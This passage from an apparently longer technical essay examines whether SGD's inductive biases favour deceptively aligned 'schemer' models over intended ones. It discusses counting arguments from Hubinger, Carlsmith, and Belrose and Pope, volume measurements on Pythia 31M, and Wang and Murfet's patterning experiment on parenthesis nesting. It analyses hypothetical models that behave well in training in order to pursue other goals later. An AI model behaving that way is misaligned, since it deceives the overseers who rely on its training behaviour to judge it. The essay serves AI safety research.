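The free-energy view does better on that point. If there are 20 parameters and the noise is isotropic, each parameter adds $T/2$ to the average loss, so the temperatures are 0.001 and 0.01. The second run's distribution has an average loss 0.09 higher than the first's and 23 nats more entropy. Its free energy is therefore 0.067 higher than the first's at the lower temperature and 0.140 lower at the higher temperature, so each run has the lower free energy at its own temperature. The theory predicts both loss levels from a measurement of the noise, but it gives no reason to prefer either run. An engineer who prefers the first is judging by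 the loss, or by errors on new data.

A deflationist can accept both distributions as predictions and leave the preference to the engineer. That loses nothing in this example if the predictions cover what happens when the engineer changes the loss.

The line between changing the loss and changing the learning rate is less clear than it seems. If the engineer multiplies the loss by ten, every minibatch gradient becomes ten times larger, so plain SGD takes exactly the same steps as it would with the original loss and ten times the learning rate. The minimum has not moved, so on the traditional view the objective is the same. However, multiplying the loss by ten divides the variance of a fixed-temperature sampler's distribution by ten, while it multiplies the variance of SGD's distribution by ten. Treating SGD as a sampler at a fixed temperature therefore gets the direction of the change wrong.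 The temperature has to be recalculated for the new loss, and in units of that loss it rises a hundredfold.

All of this assumes a single minimum. Suppose there are two equally deep minima, with curvatures 400 and 4. At a learning rate of 0.001, SGD is stable in both. At 0.01 it is unstable in the narrow one, because the learning rate times the curvature is 4 and the limit is 2. If two runs start at these different learning rates and later reduce them to zero, they can end with the same loss but different networks.

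Predicting this difference requires the learning rate and the starting weights as well as the loss. The run with the higher learning rate never settles in the narrow minimum, while the run with the lower learning rate may end in whichever minimum was closer to its starting point. A Gibbs distribution based on the loss doesn't predict the difference, because at low temperatures it makes the wide minimum ten times as probable as the narrow one whatever the learning rate.

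It makes sense to keep calling the loss the objective, because engineers choose it and can use it to compare runs. The distribution is better understood as a prediction of how a particular training procedure behaves on that loss.

### When equally good models behave differently later

Ties in training score matter for AI safety because the tied models can behave very differently once people rely on them. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) considers a model that behaves well during training only because doing so will let it pursue a different goal later. Hubinger calls this model deceptively aligned, and Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* calls it a schemer. By assumption, it does exactly as well in training as a model with the intended goal. Which of the two emerges depends on the inductive biases of training, its tendency to find some solutions more often than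 others that fit equally well.

Hubinger considers two pictures of these biases. In the first, which he calls high path dependence, the result depends on the route a training run takes. As evidence he cites copies of the language model BERT that generalized very differently after researchers fine-tuned them on the same data. His argument for deception in this case depends on the order of changes. Once a model understands its training process, one small change that turns its existing goals into long-term ones can be enough for it to start scoring well, while giving it the intended goal would take many separate improvements. This argument doesn't involve volume, so if it is right, someone who knew the posterior perfectly still could not tell which model to expect.

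In the other picture, low path dependence, similar training runs all reach essentially the same simple solution. Hubinger leans slightly toward this picture and cites the function-counting experiments of Mingard and colleagues in its favour. But those experiments classified networks by their answers on ordinary test images, where a deceptive model and an honest one would give the same answers and so count as the same function. The experiments therefore can't show how often either kind of model would arise.

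Hubinger begins his comparison of simplicity by counting. He finds essentially one way for a model to have exactly the intended goal built in, more ways for it to contain a pointer to that goal, and far more long-term goals that would lead it to deceive. Carlsmith gives a similar argument. Schemers can have many different goals and still score well, whereas other high-scoring models need fairly specific ones. There are thus "more" schemers, so other things equal, one should expect SGD to select one. Carlsmith finds a looser version more persuasive, which concludes only that the possibility of a schemer deserves substantial weight because there are many ways for a model to become one.

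### Why a count is not enough

Belrose and Pope respond with a parody of the counting argument. There are 100 million ways to choose two numbers below 10,000, and 19,999 possible sums. If a network learns addition from 992 examples, about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit those examples perfectly. Almost all of them give arbitrary answers on unseen pairs, and one drawn uniformly at random would get about one unseen sum in 20,000 right. By the same reasoning, networks should never generalize, but they do.

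A lack of bad networks also can't be why the parody fails. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks that had nearly perfect training accuracy but performed no better than chance on the test set. These networks were usually close in weight space to the good networks that SGD finds.

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger objects that the parody misuses the mathematics, so its failure shows nothing about counting arguments for deception, though he adds that he has no airtight proof that deception is likely. The parody counts functions, which favours memorization, but many settings of the weights can implement the same function, and simpler functions tend to have more of them. Another comment illustrates this with a one-megabyte (8-million-bit) program. If a lookup table of the training data fills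 half the space, the other 4 million bits are free, which allows $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$ versions. If a general rule needs only one kilobyte, it has $2^{7{,}992{,}000}$ versions, so counting programs favours the general rule.

With continuous weights, both kinds of solution have infinitely many versions, so one can't compare them by counting. One needs a measure, a rule that assigns a size to each region of weight space. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to explain the problem. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and one wants to know the probability that a random chord (a straight line joining two points of the circle) is longer than the triangle's sides. This has no answer until one specifies how to draw the chord. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius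 and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

For a trained network, the training procedure does the drawing. Among functions that fit the data equally well, one can write the odds of a deceptive outcome as

$$\frac{P(\text{deceptive})}{P(\text{intended})}=N\cdot\frac{v_D}{v_I}\cdot\frac{r_D}{r_I}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of deceptive functions for each intended one, and $v_D$ and $v_I$ are the average volumes of weight space that a deceptive function and an intended function fill, measured under the distribution of starting weights. The factors $r_D$ and $r_I$ correct for how much more or less often training finds each kind of function than expected from its volume.

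Suppose there are $N = 1{,}000$ deceptive functions for each intended one, and the probability that training finds a function is exactly proportional to its volume in parameter space. If each deceptive function fills $2^{-20}$ times the volume of an intended one, the intended outcome is about 1,000 times more likely than deception. If the ratio is $2^{-5}$, deception is about 31 times more likely. The two outcomes are equally likely when a deceptive function takes about 10 more bits to specify than an intended one. In the experiments of Mingard and colleagues, SGD typically differed from the posterior by a factor of ten, which would shift that threshold by about 3 bits.

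Hubinger addresses volume by arguing that a deceptive model needs fewer bits in its weights, because it can store a simple goal and work out the desired behaviour as it runs, though this takes more computation. But this is an informal estimate of program length, and the volume of weights that implement the program in a real network could be very different.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their parody alone cannot support that number, since refuting an argument for a conclusion doesn't make the conclusion improbable. They also give reasons to think scheming is unlikely, such as that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns what training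 tends to find. However, they present it only briefly, and it's hard to say how strongly such a bias would act on a large model that already responds to subtle cues.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argues, more moderately, that counting provides some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how training works. One commenter objects that friendly goals would occupy a tiny fraction of almost any space of goals, whatever the measure. The author replies that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution often produces intelligent animals with legs. This analogy shows that selection can produce very rare outcomes, but selection can act on legs because they affect survival. In Hubinger's scenario, whether the model is honest or deceptive doesn't affect its training score, so selection by that score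 can't favour the honest one.

### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose try to measure volume directly. They start from a trained network and move away from it in a straight line until the average KL divergence between the old and new predictions reaches a small threshold. All the networks reachable this way form a neighbourhood, whose local volume is the probability that a random draw of starting weights lands inside it.

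With a uniform measure, one can estimate the volume by choosing random directions, finding the distance $r$ to the edge in each, and averaging $r^n$, where $n$ is the number of weights. In a large network, this estimate is almost always millions of orders of magnitude too small. Doubling $r$ in one direction multiplies its contribution by $2^n$, so a few very flat directions dominate the average, and a random sample misses them. Scherlis and Belrose sample flat directions more often, using gradient statistics that Adam already stores, and correct for the uneven sampling. Because their method very rarely overestimates by much, they treat larger estimates as more accurate.

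For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated chance of drawing a network from the starting distribution that is within 0.01 nats of the trained one is about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. That is roughly 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits a standard format uses to store each weight. The estimated chance may be too low, the trained weights may lie far out in the tails of the starting distribution, or both.

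Scherlis and Belrose also find that networks that overfit have smaller neighbourhoods than networks that generalize well. This fits the idea that training finds good networks because they take up more space, but testing that idea would also require measuring how often training finds each kind. They think training probably doesn't sample from the posterior in real networks. They endorse a weaker hypothesis, that the probability of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume under the starting distribution. This hypothesis can also fail when the learning rate is high. In the example with curvatures of 400 and 4, it gives odds of about ten to one in favour of the wide minimum at both learning rates, but the run with the higher learning rate can't settle in the narrow minimum.

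If 10 bits can decide between an honest and a deceptive model, these measurements are far too coarse to predict which one training would produce. The improved estimate is still likely to be a lower bound, and nobody knows how far below the true value it is for a large network. The definition of a neighbourhood is also a problem because it averages the divergence over a dataset, so two networks that differ only on inputs outside the dataset can belong to the same neighbourhood.

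### Changing the outcome through the data

When two solutions fit the training data equally well, engineers can often separate them by adding examples on which they differ. A comment on Belrose and Pope's essay describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023) in which an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game learned to go right instead, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. Adding examples doesn't help with a deceptive model that gives the right answer on every training example.

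Wang and Murfet claim to steer training without any examples that separate the candidates. They call their method patterning, and it uses the fact that the posterior depends on the training data. For each example, they estimate how much some property of the posterior would change if the example had slightly more weight. They call these rates of change susceptibilities. If a matrix $\chi$ contains the susceptibilities, a small change $dh$ in the weights of the examples changes the properties by $d\mu=\chi\,dh$. To produce a desired change, one solves for

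$$dh=\chi^{\dagger}d\mu,$$

where $\chi^\dagger$, the pseudoinverse of $\chi$, gives the smallest suitable reweighting.

They first applied this to the induction circuit of a language model with 3 million parameters, which continues a repeated phrase by copying what came after it the last time. Giving the relevant tokens zero weight in the loss almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, and giving them two or four times the normal weight made it form sooner. This shows that the susceptibilities identified the right data, but most theories of learning would also predict that a network doesn't learn a pattern that is left out of the loss.

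In the second, more informative experiment, transformers learned to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested. The training data left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, so a network could classify all the training data correctly either by checking the nesting or by only checking that the numbers were equal. Testing the network on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because only a network that checks the nesting rejects them.

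Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so in singular learning theory the posterior should favour the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet looked for examples that would change the two LLCs by different amounts and found two types. Strings of the first type are correctly nested except for an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end. Strings of the second type have nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, but the running count of closing parentheses is higher for most of the string. They generated more strings of each type and trained 100 networks on each version of the data.

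| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | 0.497 |

Adding almost-nested strings raised the LLC of the nesting solutions, as intended, and afterwards all 100 networks used counting solutions. Wang and Murfet expected that adding almost-equal strings would shift the networks toward nesting by raising the LLC of the counting solutions. The networks did shift toward nesting, but the LLCs of both kinds of solution fell, and those of the nesting solutions fell further. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a formula that assumes infinitesimal changes.

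The experiment shows that engineers can change which rule a model learns without giving either rule a lower loss than the other, because both still classify every training string correctly. Wang and Murfet also present it as further evidence that SGD finds the solutions that the posterior favours. That is harder to establish, because adding strings changes the gradients at every step as well as the posterior. If almost-nested strings make the nesting rule slower to learn, the same result would follow from any account in which the model ends up with the rule it learns faster. A better test would use data that lower a rule's LLC but make the rule slower to learn.

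The results on the original data are also some evidence against the Bayesian explanation. A mean accuracy of 0.31 means odds of roughly two to one in favour of counting. With 100,000 training strings, for example, the leading term of the posterior's formula gives those odds only if the two LLCs differ by about 0.07. A difference of 1 would give odds of 100,000 to one. Terms the formula leaves out could offset a larger difference, but it would be a coincidence if they nearly cancelled it.

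Even if SGD prefers solutions with low LLCs, they may not be the solutions developers want. As Levine points out, nothing in singular learning theory guarantees that the preferred solution implements the intended behaviour rather than a shortcut that matches it on the training data. Patterning could in principle correct a bad preference, but Wang and Murfet first had to measure susceptibilities in 30 trained networks, which they sorted using the omitted strings. To use the method against deception, researchers would need examples of deceptive models and a reliable way to recognize them.
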